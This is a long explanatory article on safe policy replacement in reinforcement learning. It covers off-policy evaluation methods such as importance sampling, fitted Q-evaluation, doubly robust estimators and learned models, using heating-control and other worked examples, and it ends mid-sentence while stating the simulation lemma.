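# Safe policy replacement in online learning: adopting a new controller only when off-policy evaluation shows it beats the one in use

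## What does it mean to keep the current controller until a new one is shown to be better?

Safe policy replacement is a way of updating a controller using data from its own operation. The existing controller stays in use while a learning program trains a new one on the logged data. The same data is used to estimate how well the new controller would perform, and the system switches only if the evidence passes a preset threshold. The method belongs to reinforcement learning, which Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes as a class of methods for sequential decision making, in which a decision-maker acts on an environment, observes what follows, and tries to maximize the expected sum of its rewards.

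In an office building's heating system, for example, hot water runs through a coil, an electronic valve sets the flow, and a fixed formula adjusts the valve to keep the temperature near a target, say 20 °C in winter. The formula, called a PID controller, responds to the size of the gap between the measured and target temperatures, how long the gap has lasted and how fast it is changing. PID controllers remain the most widely used controllers in industry, according to *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026). Here the formula is the incumbent, the policy now in use. Every five minutes the building's computer records temperatures, valve position and energy use. At night a learning program trains a candidate, a proposed replacement, on most of the recorded days, and an evaluator scores it on the rest. If the candidate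 passes, it takes over the valve in the morning. If it fails, the formula keeps running, the computer records another day of data, and the program trains another candidate the next night.

*From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes a hotel system close to this loop, though it controls chilled-water valves rather than heating. The learner starts at two in the morning and makes up to 10,000 updates from recorded data, and an evaluator scores the result on held-out Sundays. Promoting a candidate means swapping one file, and rolling it back means restoring the old one. The evaluator uses four measures, such as how far the candidate's valve positions lie from those the building's own system chose. Only one of the four estimates how well the candidate would perform, and Ali and colleagues treat it as "directional only". None has a stated limit on the chance of promoting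 a worse controller, so the loop lacks a statistical test for promotion. The learned controllers have so far run only in shadow, which means the software logs their proposed valve positions but never executes them.

### States, policies and values

A state is the information the controller has when it decides, such as the indoor temperature, the hour and perhaps a weather forecast. An action is what the controller does, in this case setting a valve position. A policy, or controller, is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. *Experimental analysis of data-driven control for a building heating system* (2015) shows a policy as a map over time of day and indoor temperature, black where the heating switches on and white where it switches off. That policy is deterministic because it assigns probability one to a single action in each state. Another policy might, in some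 state, switch the heating on with probability 0.9 and leave it off with probability 0.1. The difference matters for evaluation because a log from a controller that always takes the same action in a given state contains no data on the alternatives there.

The controller receives a reward after each action, a number that scores the result. In the hotel system, the comfort part of the reward is zero while the temperature stays within half a degree of its target and falls to its lowest value at two degrees off. Other terms penalise energy use and valve movement. An episode is a stretch of operation with a beginning and an end, such as a day, and its return is the total reward over that stretch. Designers often discount later rewards by multiplying the reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. Ali and colleagues set $\gamma = 0.98$ per five-minute step, which gives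 a reward four hours away about 38 per cent of the weight of an immediate one.

The value of a policy $\pi$ is its expected return:

$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1} r_t \;\middle|\; \pi\right]$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $T$ is the length of the episode. The expectation runs over everything that chance decides, including the weather, the occupants and any randomness in the policy itself. A single mild day therefore proves little about a heating controller.

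On-policy evaluation estimates this number by running the policy for many episodes and averaging the returns. Off-policy evaluation estimates it from data produced by another policy, called the behaviour policy, which in a running system is usually the incumbent. In the building, for example, if the formula never opens the valve before six in the morning, no amount of its data shows what happens when a controller starts heating at four. Coverage is the extent to which the logged data contain the states the candidate would visit and the actions it would choose.

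### Why not simply try the candidate?

Trying a new controller is reasonable in some settings, but *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) starts from applications in which running a bad policy is costly or even dangerous. Brunskill (2018) uses the example of insulin dosing in *Lecture 12*, a class on learning from logged data. A simple rule computes the injection from two terms: the patient's blood glucose above target divided by one constant, and the size of the meal divided by another. A learner could tune both constants to the patient, but if it tunes them by trial, a poor guess sends the patient's blood sugar too high or too low.

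Industrial plants face a milder version of the same problem. They have years of records from their existing controllers, and deploying an untested one is expensive. Yet the *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) still calls off-policy evaluation underexplored in that field. Offline reinforcement learning, now a branch of its own, learns a policy from a fixed log. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) recommends it where interaction with the real system is undesirable or impractical, but says its main weakness is that the learned policy may run into situations the log barely contains.

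A simulator avoids the danger only to the extent that it resembles the building. The case study *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control* (2026) tested a simulation-trained controller on simulated versions of its building with degraded insulation, to gauge how much performance it might lose in a real one.

The most direct alternative is a live A/B trial, in which the two controllers take turns and the operator compares the results, without having to infer what would have happened under actions nobody took. Ali and colleagues plan such a trial on alternate days. They calculate that measuring a 10 per cent energy saving to within half its size would take about four weeks, and a 5 per cent saving about four months, even at the loose standard of 68 per cent confidence. Throughout that period, the hotel would use the candidate controller every other day, even if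 it performed poorly. They consider the trial unavoidable because, in their view, sixty simulated days of replay through the production software could show that the controller was fit to take over, but only live operation could show that it was better. The replacement test is based on the opposing view that logs alone can sometimes show that a controller is better.

### Three promises that go by the name of safety

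The literature uses "safe" for at least three different promises, and much confusion comes from reading one as another.

One possible guarantee is that the final policy will be good. Most reinforcement learning theory provides something like this, showing that the learner ends up near the best available policy after enough data. This guarantee doesn't cover the months before then, when the building may be cold.

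Another promise, the one the replacement test addresses, is that every policy the system deploys will be at least as good as a baseline, the performance that a candidate must beat. Brunskill states it as a guarantee that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the algorithm will not change the policy to a worse one. The user chooses the error level $\delta$, which is the largest accepted probability of adopting a policy worse than the baseline; Thomas and colleagues used 0.05. This probability reflects randomness in the data: the logged days may by chance make the candidate look better than it is, and $\delta$ limits how often this causes an error in a single test. For this reason, Thomas and colleagues insist that "a policy is safe" is a statement about what one can justifiably believe from the data, not about the policy itself.

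The third promise is that no single action will ever be unsafe: the valve never slams shut, and the pump never delivers a lethal dose. This does not follow from the second promise, because value is an average. Brunskill has a neat example. Policy 1 pays a billion with probability one in a million and otherwise nothing, for an expected reward of about 1,000. Policy 2 pays 999 or 1,000 with equal probability, for an expected reward of 999.5. A test on expected return, given enough data, would replace policy 2 with policy 1, and the operator would then almost certainly receive nothing. Brunskill lists safe exploration and performance on a single trajectory as separate problems, with research groups of their own. (Limits on an expected cost, such as the average number of hours below 18 °C, sit somewhere in between and require a constrained version of the test.)

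Engineers usually pursue the third promise with a filter, a fixed layer that overrides individual commands. In the hotel system, no command may move a valve by more than ten percentage points from its last position, and no learned component can alter that rule. The filter doesn't stop a controller from wasting energy through small valve movements. A controller can also beat the incumbent on average while occasionally giving a command that only a filter would stop, so a system that needs both promises needs a filter as well as a test against the incumbent.

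Small policy steps are a separate precaution. The learner keeps each new policy close to the current one, as the hotel's nightly learner does by penalising distance from the deployed policy's valve position. This limits how much can go wrong in one night and keeps the candidate near the data, so it is easier to evaluate. But a small step can still make the policy worse, and twenty such steps in a row add up. Preventing this requires showing that each step is an improvement, which the earliest work on the subject tried to do by proof.

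### From small steps to tests

Policy iteration, a method from 1960, alternates between computing the value of each action under the current policy and switching to a policy that takes the action with the highest computed value in each state. With exact values, each policy is at least as good as the last. Metelli, Pirotta and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Policy Iteration*, explain that when the values are only estimates, the new policy may be worse than the old one, and performance typically climbs at first and then gets stuck or oscillates. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, quote a bound that allows performance to drop by up to $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times the largest estimation error. At the hotel's discount of 0.98, that is 98 times the error.

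Kakade and Langford's answer was conservative policy iteration. It does not jump to the greedy policy $\pi'$ but mixes a little of it into the current policy $\pi$:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a|s) = (1-\alpha)\,\pi(a|s) + \alpha\,\pi'(a|s)$$

How large may $\alpha$ be? They define the policy advantage $\mathbb{A}$ as the average gain from letting $\pi'$ choose one action and then returning to $\pi$, taken over the states that $\pi$ visits. Writing $\eta$ for value scaled to lie between 0 and $R$, the maximum reward, and $m$ for the largest such gain or loss in any single state, they prove

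$$\eta(\pi_{\text{new}}) - \eta(\pi) \;\geq\; \frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma}\left(\mathbb{A} - \frac{2\alpha\gamma m}{1-\gamma(1-\alpha)}\right)$$

The first term is the expected gain. The second is a penalty because the new policy steers the system into other states, where an average over the old states may be inaccurate. For small $\alpha$, the gain outweighs the penalty. Choosing $\alpha = (1-\gamma)\mathbb{A}/4R$ guarantees an improvement of at least $\mathbb{A}^2/8R$. The algorithm estimates $\mathbb{A}$ from new trajectories, stops if the estimate is too small, and otherwise mixes and repeats. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every update improves the policy.

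Suppose $R = 1$, $\gamma = 0.98$ and $\mathbb{A} = 0.1$, which is a fairly large advantage. Then $\alpha$ is 0.0005 and the guaranteed gain is 0.00125. A controller that decides every five minutes would take an action from the new policy about once a week. The data are also hard to collect. Each sample includes one action chosen uniformly at random, and each trajectory starts from a "restart distribution", a spread of starting states that the designer selects to include rare ones, but nobody can reset an occupied building to a chosen state. The guarantee also concerns performance from those artificial starting states, and Kakade and Langford state that one cannot in general improve performance from the real ones at every update too.

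Later work allowed larger steps. In *Safe Policy Iteration*, Pirotta, Restelli and colleagues (2013) search at each iteration for the policy with the largest guaranteed improvement over the current one, and stop when they find none. Metelli and colleagues tightened the bounds and let the mixing weight vary by state and by action, which speeds up improvement. They trace some of the most successful algorithms in reinforcement learning to the same trade-off between moving far and staying where the estimates hold. Those algorithms preserve the small steps better than they preserve the proof of improvement. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025) noted that neither conservative nor safe policy iteration yet had a version that kept its per-step guarantee under function approximation, where a fitted function such as a neural network replaces a table of values.

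Thomas and colleagues base the guarantee on a statistical test that is separate from the learning algorithm. They first tried conservative policy iteration on a four-by-four grid, about the smallest problem in the field, and found that it needed more than the roughly 1,400 trajectories covered by their plot to make a single change. They add that the 2002 analysis was meant to show how the method scales, not to promise safety in practice. Their own approach, high-confidence policy improvement, lets any learning algorithm propose a candidate, however large the step, and then tests it on data set aside for that purpose. A poor learner slows progress because its candidates fail the test, but it does not weaken the guarantee. The approach needs more data than ordinary learning algorithms do.

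### The choices left to the designer

Anyone who builds such a system has to make four choices. The first is the evaluator, the method that estimates the candidate's value from data collected by another controller. It may reweight the logged returns, as Thomas and colleagues do, or run the candidate in a model learned from the log.

The next choice is how strong the evidence must be. An estimate slightly above the current controller's value is weak evidence when the estimate is noisy, so the usual rule is to adopt the new controller only if a lower confidence bound on its value exceeds the current controller's value. This bound is computed from the data and exceeds the new controller's true value with probability at most $\delta$.

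Papers define the baseline differently. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) uses the policy that collected the data. Thomas and colleagues let the user choose any number and, in their experiments, set it to the estimated performance of the initial policy. That choice suits an operator who wants assurance that learning will never leave the building worse off than under the old formula. But if the third controller is far better than the formula, a fourth that is worse than the third can still pass. Raising the baseline to the performance of the latest controller in use guards against this, but makes every later test harder to pass.

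Methods also differ in what they do after rejecting a new controller. Conservative and safe policy iteration stop and return the current policy. The algorithm of Thomas and colleagues returns "no solution found", and its incremental version keeps running the accepted policy with the highest expected performance, collects another batch of trajectories and tests again. Learning can then continue for as long as the system runs, but every further test is another chance to adopt a worse controller by mistake.

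## How can a controller be judged from data that another controller produced?

A replacement test requires an estimate of the candidate's value. The incumbent chose every action in the log, so averaging the logged returns estimates the incumbent's value. Two families of methods address this problem. Importance sampling weights each logged episode according to how likely the candidate was to take the same actions. Direct methods use the log to fit a function that predicts future reward, then compute the candidate's value from the predictions. Many later estimators combine the two.

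### Reweighting the log

Suppose a system makes one decision per episode, A or B, with a return of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The incumbent picks A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2. The candidate would pick A with probability 0.1 and B with probability 0.9. A succeeds 50 per cent of the time and B 70 per cent, though the operator doesn't know this. The incumbent's value is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.54, and the candidate's is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.68.

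In 1,000 logged decisions, the incumbent picks A about 800 times and B about 200 times. The candidate would have picked them about 100 and 900 times. To make the log resemble the candidate's behaviour, the evaluator counts each A as 0.1/0.8 = 0.125 of a decision and each B as 0.9/0.2 = 4.5 decisions. These two numbers are the importance weights. About 400 of the logged A's and 140 of the logged B's succeeded, so the weighted mean is

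$$\frac{400 \times 0.125 + 140 \times 4.5}{1000} = 0.68$$

which is the candidate's value. The calculation uses the logged outcomes and the two controllers' action probabilities, and nothing else.

Longer episodes work the same way. Under a policy $\pi$, an episode $\tau$ has probability

$$p(\tau|\pi) = \mu(s_1)\prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(a_t|s_t)\,P(r_t, s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t)$$

where $\mu$ is the distribution of starting states and $P$ describes how the environment responds. Dividing the probability under the candidate $\pi_e$ by the probability under the behaviour policy $\pi_b$ cancels both $\mu$ and $P$, which leaves

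$$w(\tau) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi_e(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t|s_t)}$$

So the evaluator can compute the weight without knowing how a building responds to its valves. Multiplying each return $R(\tau)$ by its weight and averaging over the episodes that the behaviour policy produces gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}[w(\tau)R(\tau)] = \sum_\tau p(\tau|\pi_b)\,\frac{p(\tau|\pi_e)}{p(\tau|\pi_b)}\,R(\tau) = \sum_\tau p(\tau|\pi_e)R(\tau) = V(\pi_e)$$

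The estimator is therefore unbiased, meaning that its estimates average to the candidate's true value over many possible logs. The estimate from any single log can still be far from that value.

### From one decision to ten

The likely error of a single estimate depends on how much the weights vary. Their mean is always 1, so the mean squared weight measures their spread. For one decision, it is 0.8 × 0.125² + 0.2 × 4.5² = 4.0625. If an episode consists of ten independent decisions like this one, the weights multiply and the mean squared weight is 4.0625 to the tenth power, or about 1.2 million.

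The effective sample size is the number of logged episodes divided by the mean squared weight. It is a rule of thumb for how many episodes collected with the candidate itself would be about as informative. If each episode is a single decision, 1,000 logged episodes are about as informative as 246 collected with the candidate. With ten decisions per episode, it takes about 1.2 million logged episodes to match one collected with the candidate.

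This happens because the candidate and the incumbent almost never produce the same ten-decision episode. The candidate picks B ten times in a row in 35 per cent of its episodes, and the incumbent does so about once in ten million. An episode in the log with ten B's gets a weight of 3.4 million, while a typical one, with eight A's and two B's, gets a weight of about one millionth. Almost every log of realistic size lacks the episodes that matter most, so the estimate is almost always far too low. The rare log that contains one gives an estimate that is far too high. The average over all logs is still exactly right, but this doesn't help an operator who has only one log.

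Analysts usually compute the effective sample size from the logged weights, as $(\sum w_i)^2/\sum w_i^2$. The result is always at least 1, and it is most reassuring when the log happens to contain none of the large weights.

Importance sampling over long episodes works only for candidates that hardly differ from the incumbent. For example, a controller that decides every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day. If each day is one episode, the effective sample size is at least a tenth of the number of days logged only when the mean squared weight per decision is at most about 1.008. If the incumbent always picks action A with probability 0.8, the candidate must then pick it with a probability between about 0.76 and 0.84.

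### What the log must contain

The derivation assumed that the evaluator knows the probability of each logged action under the behaviour policy. If the controller in use is software, its operator can store that probability with every action. In medicine, where people made the decisions, an analyst has to estimate it, and *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) notes that this makes the estimator biased. For example, *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (2026) fits a model that imitates the recorded treatment choices and mixes in 5 per cent of uniformly random choice. This keeps the estimated probabilities away from zero and the weights finite, but it adds no data on treatments that nobody gave.

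The derivation also assumed full coverage, meaning that in each state the behaviour policy must have had some chance of taking any action the candidate might take. Thomas and Brunskill (2016), in *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this condition typically rules out deterministic behaviour policies, such as the heating formula described earlier. If a deterministic candidate would have set the valve differently even once during a logged day, that day's weight is zero. If this holds for every day in the log, the estimate of the candidate's value is also zero, as Brunskill explains. Before using importance sampling, the building's operator would have to add some randomness to the formula's choices and record the probabilities.

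What happens when coverage is incomplete depends on the sign of the returns. The candidate's value is a sum over all the episodes it could produce:

$$V(\pi_e) = \sum_{\tau:\,p(\tau|\pi_b)>0} p(\tau|\pi_e)R(\tau) \;+ \sum_{\tau:\,p(\tau|\pi_b)=0} p(\tau|\pi_e)R(\tau)$$

Importance sampling estimates only the first sum, because the log never contains the episodes in the second. If no return is negative, the missing sum can't be negative either, so the expected estimate is at most the true value. Suppose the incumbent in the example always picks A. Each logged decision then has weight 0.1, and the expected estimate is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, although the candidate's value is 0.68. Thomas and colleagues rescale all returns to lie between 0 and 1, so in their test episodes missing from the log can lower the candidate's expected estimate but not raise it.

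With negative returns the error changes direction. Score the same outcomes as 0 for success and −1 for failure, and the candidate's true value is −0.32 while the expected estimate is −0.05, so the candidate looks better than it is. The hotel's comfort reward, zero at best and negative otherwise, has this form, and an evaluator would have to shift such returns above zero first. (Expected costs raise the same difficulty when there are constraints.)

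The average weight is a partial check on coverage. It should be close to 1, but it is 0.1 in the example where the incumbent always picks A. The average can also be low by chance. Coverage is complete in the ten-decision example, yet the weights in a log of 1,000 episodes usually average less than 0.1 because the rare episodes with very large weights are missing. Voloshin, Le and colleagues (2019) say in *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* that full coverage is often impossible to verify in practice.

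### Smaller weights and their price

Researchers have found several ways to reduce the spread of the weights. The cheapest uses the fact that an action in the afternoon cannot affect a reward received that morning. Per-decision importance sampling multiplies each reward only by the ratios of the actions taken up to that point:

$$\hat V_{\text{PD}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}\rho^{\,i}_{1:t}\,r^{\,i}_t, \qquad \rho_{1:t}=\prod_{k=1}^{t}\frac{\pi_e(a_k|s_k)}{\pi_b(a_k|s_k)}$$

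The estimate stays unbiased because the omitted later ratios average 1 regardless of what happened before. In the ten-decision example, the mean squared weight falls to about 4 on the first reward and about 16.5 on the second, but it is still 1.2 million on the tenth. Omitting the later ratios therefore doesn't help if the only reward comes at the end of the episode.

Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of episodes:

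$$\hat V_{\text{W}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i R_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

The weighted estimate stays within the range of the logged returns, and its variance is usually much lower than the ordinary estimate's, but it is biased. With a single episode, the weight cancels and the estimate is that episode's return, so on average it equals the incumbent's value. As more episodes arrive, the expected estimate moves towards the candidate's value. This bias can be dangerous in a replacement test, since a candidate worse than the incumbent will tend to look closer to the incumbent than it really is. Thomas and colleagues use the weighted estimate to choose among policies that pass their test, but base the test itself on the ordinary one. The weighted estimate also has a per-decision version. Jiang and Li (2015) report in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* that practitioners consider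 this version the most practical importance-sampling estimator when they need only a single best estimate.

Truncation replaces any weight above a cap $c$ with $c$. For non-negative returns, this can only lower the expected estimate. In the one-decision example, a cap of 4 lowers it from 0.68 to 0.61, which is still above the incumbent's 0.54. A cap of 2 lowers it to 0.33, so the better controller looks much worse than the incumbent. Thomas and colleagues use a variant that caps the product of weight and return. This suits a lower confidence bound because capping can only lower the estimate.

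A system that has already replaced its controller several times has logs from several policies. Multiple importance sampling treats them as if a single average policy had produced them all. If policy $\mu_m$ produced $N_m$ of the $N$ episodes, each episode gets the weight

$$w(\tau) = \frac{p(\tau|\pi_e)}{\sum_{m}\frac{N_m}{N}\,p(\tau|\mu_m)}$$

and the environment's part cancels as before. Suppose half the log comes from the incumbent and half from an earlier policy that picked A with probability 0.4 and B with 0.6. On average the log then contains 60 per cent A's and 40 per cent B's, the weights are 0.17 and 2.25, and the mean squared weight is 2.04. Weighting each half by its own policy and then pooling them would give 2.72. One policy with good coverage of B is enough to keep the weights on B small for the whole log. The system must store every old policy and recompute each episode's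 probability under all of them. Daoudi, Formoso and colleagues (2023), in *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, combine this weighting with a cap. Their guarantee needs a condition that the learner cannot check one candidate at a time: every policy it might ever propose must stay within a bounded statistical distance of the mixture of past ones.

### Fitting the value instead

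Fitted Q-evaluation, a direct method, avoids importance weights altogether. It learns a function $\hat Q(s,a)$, the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the candidate from then on. It starts with $\hat Q_0 = 0$ and repeats a regression over all logged steps:

$$\hat Q_k = \arg\min_{Q}\sum_{i,t}\left(Q(s^i_t,a^i_t) - r^i_t - \gamma\sum_{a'}\pi_e(a'|s^i_{t+1})\,\hat Q_{k-1}(s^i_{t+1},a')\right)^2$$

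The first round learns the immediate reward. The next learns the immediate reward plus what the candidate would collect one step later, and each further round looks one step further ahead. The candidate enters only through the average over its next actions $a'$, so the log can come from any policy. Averaging $\hat Q$ over the logged starting states and the candidate's first actions then gives the estimated value. (A relative of this method learns a model of the environment and simulates the candidate in it.)

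Fitted Q-evaluation does not multiply probability ratios over the steps of an episode, but it depends on how well a table or neural network can represent the true values. Jiang and Li warn that the resulting bias is hard to quantify from data, so they consider such estimates untrustworthy on their own. Gaps in coverage also have less predictable effects than they do with importance sampling. If the incumbent always picks A, importance sampling gives 0.05 on average. Fitted Q-evaluation gives 0.05 plus 0.9 times the fitted function's value for B, and because there is no data on B, the result could be anything from 0.05 to 0.95.

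Doubly robust estimators use a fitted value function as a first guess and importance weights to correct it. In the form that Thomas and Brunskill derive,

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}} = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\left[\hat V(s^i_1) + \sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}\rho^i_{1:t}\left(r^i_t + \gamma\hat V(s^i_{t+1}) - \hat Q(s^i_t,a^i_t)\right)\right]$$

where $\hat V(s)$ is the average of $\hat Q(s,a)$ over the candidate's actions. The inner bracket is the gap between what happened at a step and what the function predicted. Suppose that in the one-decision example the function has the right value for A but puts B's success rate at 0.6 instead of 0.7. The first guess is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.59. Logged B's succeed more often than predicted, by 0.1 on average, and they make up a fifth of the log with weight 4.5, so the correction adds 0.2 × 4.5 × 0.1 = 0.09. The total is 0.68 again.

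"Doubly" refers to the two ways of getting a good estimate. If the action probabilities are right, the estimate is unbiased even if the function is inaccurate. If the probabilities are only guesses, an accurate function still keeps the error small. The function must be trained on different episodes from the ones it helps to evaluate. In a replacement test this requires no extra data because, as Jiang and Li note, the data that trained the candidate can also train the function.

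The following figures come from applying the formulas to the example's 1,000 logged decisions. For comparison, the gap between the two controllers is 0.14.

| Estimator | Expected estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary importance sampling | 0.68 | 0.049 |
| Weights capped at 4 | 0.61 | 0.043 |
| Weights capped at 2 | 0.33 | 0.021 |
| Weighted importance sampling | about 0.68 | 0.029 |
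| Two past policies, 500 decisions each | 0.68 | 0.030 |
| Doubly robust, B's rate wrongly set to 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.030 |
| Doubly robust, exact success rates | 0.68 | 0.029 |
| Running the candidate 1,000 times | 0.68 | 0.015 |

Even a perfect function leaves the doubly robust error at twice that of a live trial. What remains is the randomness of the outcomes themselves, multiplied by the weights, and the function cannot predict it. Jiang and Li prove that this limit is general. If the evaluator assumes nothing about the environment's structure, no unbiased estimator can have a variance below

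$$\sum_{t=1}^{T+1}\mathbb{E}\left[\rho_{1:t-1}^2\,\mathbb{V}_t[V(s_t)]\right]$$

where $\mathbb{V}_t[V(s_t)]$ measures how much chance alone moves the candidate's prospects at step $t$. (The proof puts all reward at the end of the episode, which explains the extra term.) The squared cumulative weights are still there, so a long horizon remains expensive unless the evaluator accepts some bias or knows something about the system. Such knowledge can be worth a great deal. An evaluator who knew that the ten decisions were independent could weight each reward by its own action's ratio alone, and the mean squared weight would stay at 4.

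Thomas and Brunskill accept some bias. Their weighted doubly robust estimator divides the importance weights at each step by their sum. Another of their estimators, MAGIC, uses importance weights for the first few steps of an episode and a learned model for the rest. It computes an estimate for each of several switching points and combines them to minimise estimated variance plus squared bias. Measuring the bias directly would require knowing the value being estimated, so MAGIC approximates it by each estimate's distance from a confidence interval around the weighted doubly robust estimate.

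### How the estimators compare

The early experiments used small problems. Thomas and Brunskill ran 128 trials per setting, and the weighted doubly robust estimator had the lowest error among those using importance weights, sometimes by a factor of more than ten. A learned model beat it on a problem built so that the model quickly became correct. On another problem, the model could not represent the system, and its error stopped falling however many episodes they added. *Intrinsically Efficient, Stable, and Bounded Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) found a similar pattern on Windy GridWorld, a toy navigation task, with two policies that differed only slightly. With 250 evaluation episodes, the typical error was 2.9 for the direct method, 0.64 for per-decision importance sampling, 0.49 for its weighted version and 0.17 for the doubly robust estimator. Tripling the data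 reduced the direct method's error only to 2.6, while the doubly robust estimator's fell to 0.09.

Jiang and Li also tested whether a better estimator leads to better replacements. They used Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which an underpowered car must rock its way up a hill. From a range of candidates, they adopted the one with the highest cautious estimate, and kept the incumbent if none beat it. The doubly robust estimator led to far more improvement than importance sampling, mainly because with importance sampling they could not accept a candidate very different from the incumbent. But most of the candidates were good, so any method that accepted more of them would have looked better. They therefore repeated the experiment with candidates trained to do badly, and with 5,000 episodes the doubly robust estimator was at least as safe as importance sampling.

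A larger benchmark by Voloshin and colleagues compared 33 estimators in eight environments, from short walks on a graph to an Atari racing game. It repeated each condition ten times and used 10,000 live runs to establish each candidate's true value. No estimator was consistently the most accurate. MAGIC combined with fitted Q-evaluation came within 10 per cent of the best error in 30.0 per cent of conditions, fitted Q-evaluation alone in 23.7 per cent, and the best pure importance-sampling method in 4.7 per cent. Doubly robust methods were often less accurate than simple direct methods when the environment was random, the episodes were long or the action probabilities were estimated. They were more accurate when there was plenty of data or the value function was badly wrong.

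They also found that lengthening the episodes made errors about ten times worse, while a comparable increase in the difference between the two policies made them about a hundred times worse, which is one more reason to keep policy steps small. In the racing game, with episodes of 1,000 steps, no direct method clearly beat a plain average of the logged returns. Using that average assumes that the candidate performs exactly as well as the incumbent, so in that setting the evaluators were almost no help in deciding whether to replace the incumbent.

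*Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation* (2021) moved the comparison to larger and longer tasks. According to *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022), it scores six baseline methods on absolute error and on regret, the value lost by picking the policy that the estimates rank first. The distinction matters for a replacement test because an evaluator that overestimates every candidate by the same amount ranks them perfectly but would pass bad candidates against a fixed baseline.

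Newer work still uses these methods as baselines. *STITCH-OPE* (2025) generates artificial episodes by joining short pieces of logged ones, and compares this approach with fitted Q-evaluation, doubly robust estimation, importance sampling and learned models on ten candidate policies per task. Other work examines weaknesses in the older methods. *Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression* (2026) replaced the squared error in the value regression with an estimate of the whole distribution of returns. In 400 simulated trials with rewards so prone to extremes that their variance is infinite, all the new method's estimates fell within 0.2 of zero, while a notable share of the squared-error estimates fell outside that range. A heating system with bounded rewards would not produce such extremes, but a log with rare, very large losses might contain them.

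*Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies doubly robust estimation to language models. The incumbent generates one response, while the candidate generates $N$ and returns the one that a scoring program rates highest. Coverage holds because the candidate only returns text that the incumbent could have generated, and the importance weight never exceeds $N$. A company that uses the model through a commercial interface does not see the probability of a response, but Schweisthal and colleagues show that the weight depends only on how the response's score ranks among the incumbent's responses, which the company can estimate by drawing more of them. The estimate becomes less precise as $N$ grows. When scores have no ties, the mean squared weight is about $N^2/(2N-1)$, so at $N = 16$ a log of 1,000 responses has an effective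 sample size of about 120. The company still needs the estimate because scores can be misleading. On a set of 1,319 mathematics problems, the average score of the chosen response kept rising with $N$, while the share of correct answers peaked and then fell.

No estimator is best in general, so some researchers report several. The medical study on note redundancy reports four for each policy: a learned model, fitted Q-evaluation, weighted importance sampling and the weighted doubly robust estimator. Agreement among them is reassuring only where the log has good coverage, since all four depend on the same data. For a replacement test, the operator also has to choose one estimator in advance, because picking the most favourable of the four results would lead to adopting worse controllers more often than the stated error level allows.

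## Can a learned model of the system be the judge?

An evaluator can build a simulator from the log and run both controllers in it, instead of reweighting the log. This works for candidates that importance sampling cannot handle, such as a deterministic controller that makes 288 decisions a day. But the estimate includes the simulator's errors, and simulating more days does not average them out.

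### Running both controllers in the model

The evaluator first fits a transition model $\hat P(s'|s,a)$, which predicts the next state from the current state and action. In the building, this could be a regression that predicts the indoor temperature five minutes ahead from the current temperature, the weather and the valve position. If the designer's formula doesn't already supply the reward, the evaluator fits a function for that too. It also fits one for each quantity that has a limit, such as time spent below 18 °C.

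The evaluator then picks a starting state from the log, say midnight on a January day. The incumbent chooses valve positions and the model supplies the resulting temperatures until the simulated day ends. The evaluator repeats the day with the candidate, using the same starting state and weather. After a few thousand pairs, it averages each controller's returns and subtracts one average from the other.

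A model-based estimate uses no probability ratios, so it has no importance weights that can become very large. The model needs only enough examples of each action in each kind of state, not whole days that match the candidate's behaviour, and it can join pieces of different days into a day that never occurred. In *Bootstrapping with Models*, Hanna, Stone and Niekum (2016) recommend models for deterministic candidates and for logs whose behaviour policy is unknown, such as records of doctors' decisions. They add that a deterministic incumbent is a problem even for a model.

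In exchange, the evaluator accepts model bias, the error that comes from a wrong model and does not vanish with more simulated runs. Hanna and colleagues trace it to two sources. The first is missing data. Where the log has no example of an action in some state, the software has to assume an outcome. In their experiments with Mountain Car, the hill-climbing task described earlier, it assumed that the car stayed where it was, which lowered the estimates. More data on the missing actions removes this error. The second source is a model class that doesn't include the real system, as when a straight line is fitted to a curve, and this error remains however much data is collected.

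### How a small error becomes a large one

The simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002, limits how far a policy's value in a model can be from its true value. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state it for two decision processes with the same states, actions and discount factor, and with rewards between 0 and 1. One is the real system and the other is the model. In every state, the policy's expected reward differs between them by at most $\epsilon_R$. The probabilities of the next states differ by at most $\epsilon_T$, adding up the absolute differences over all next states. Then

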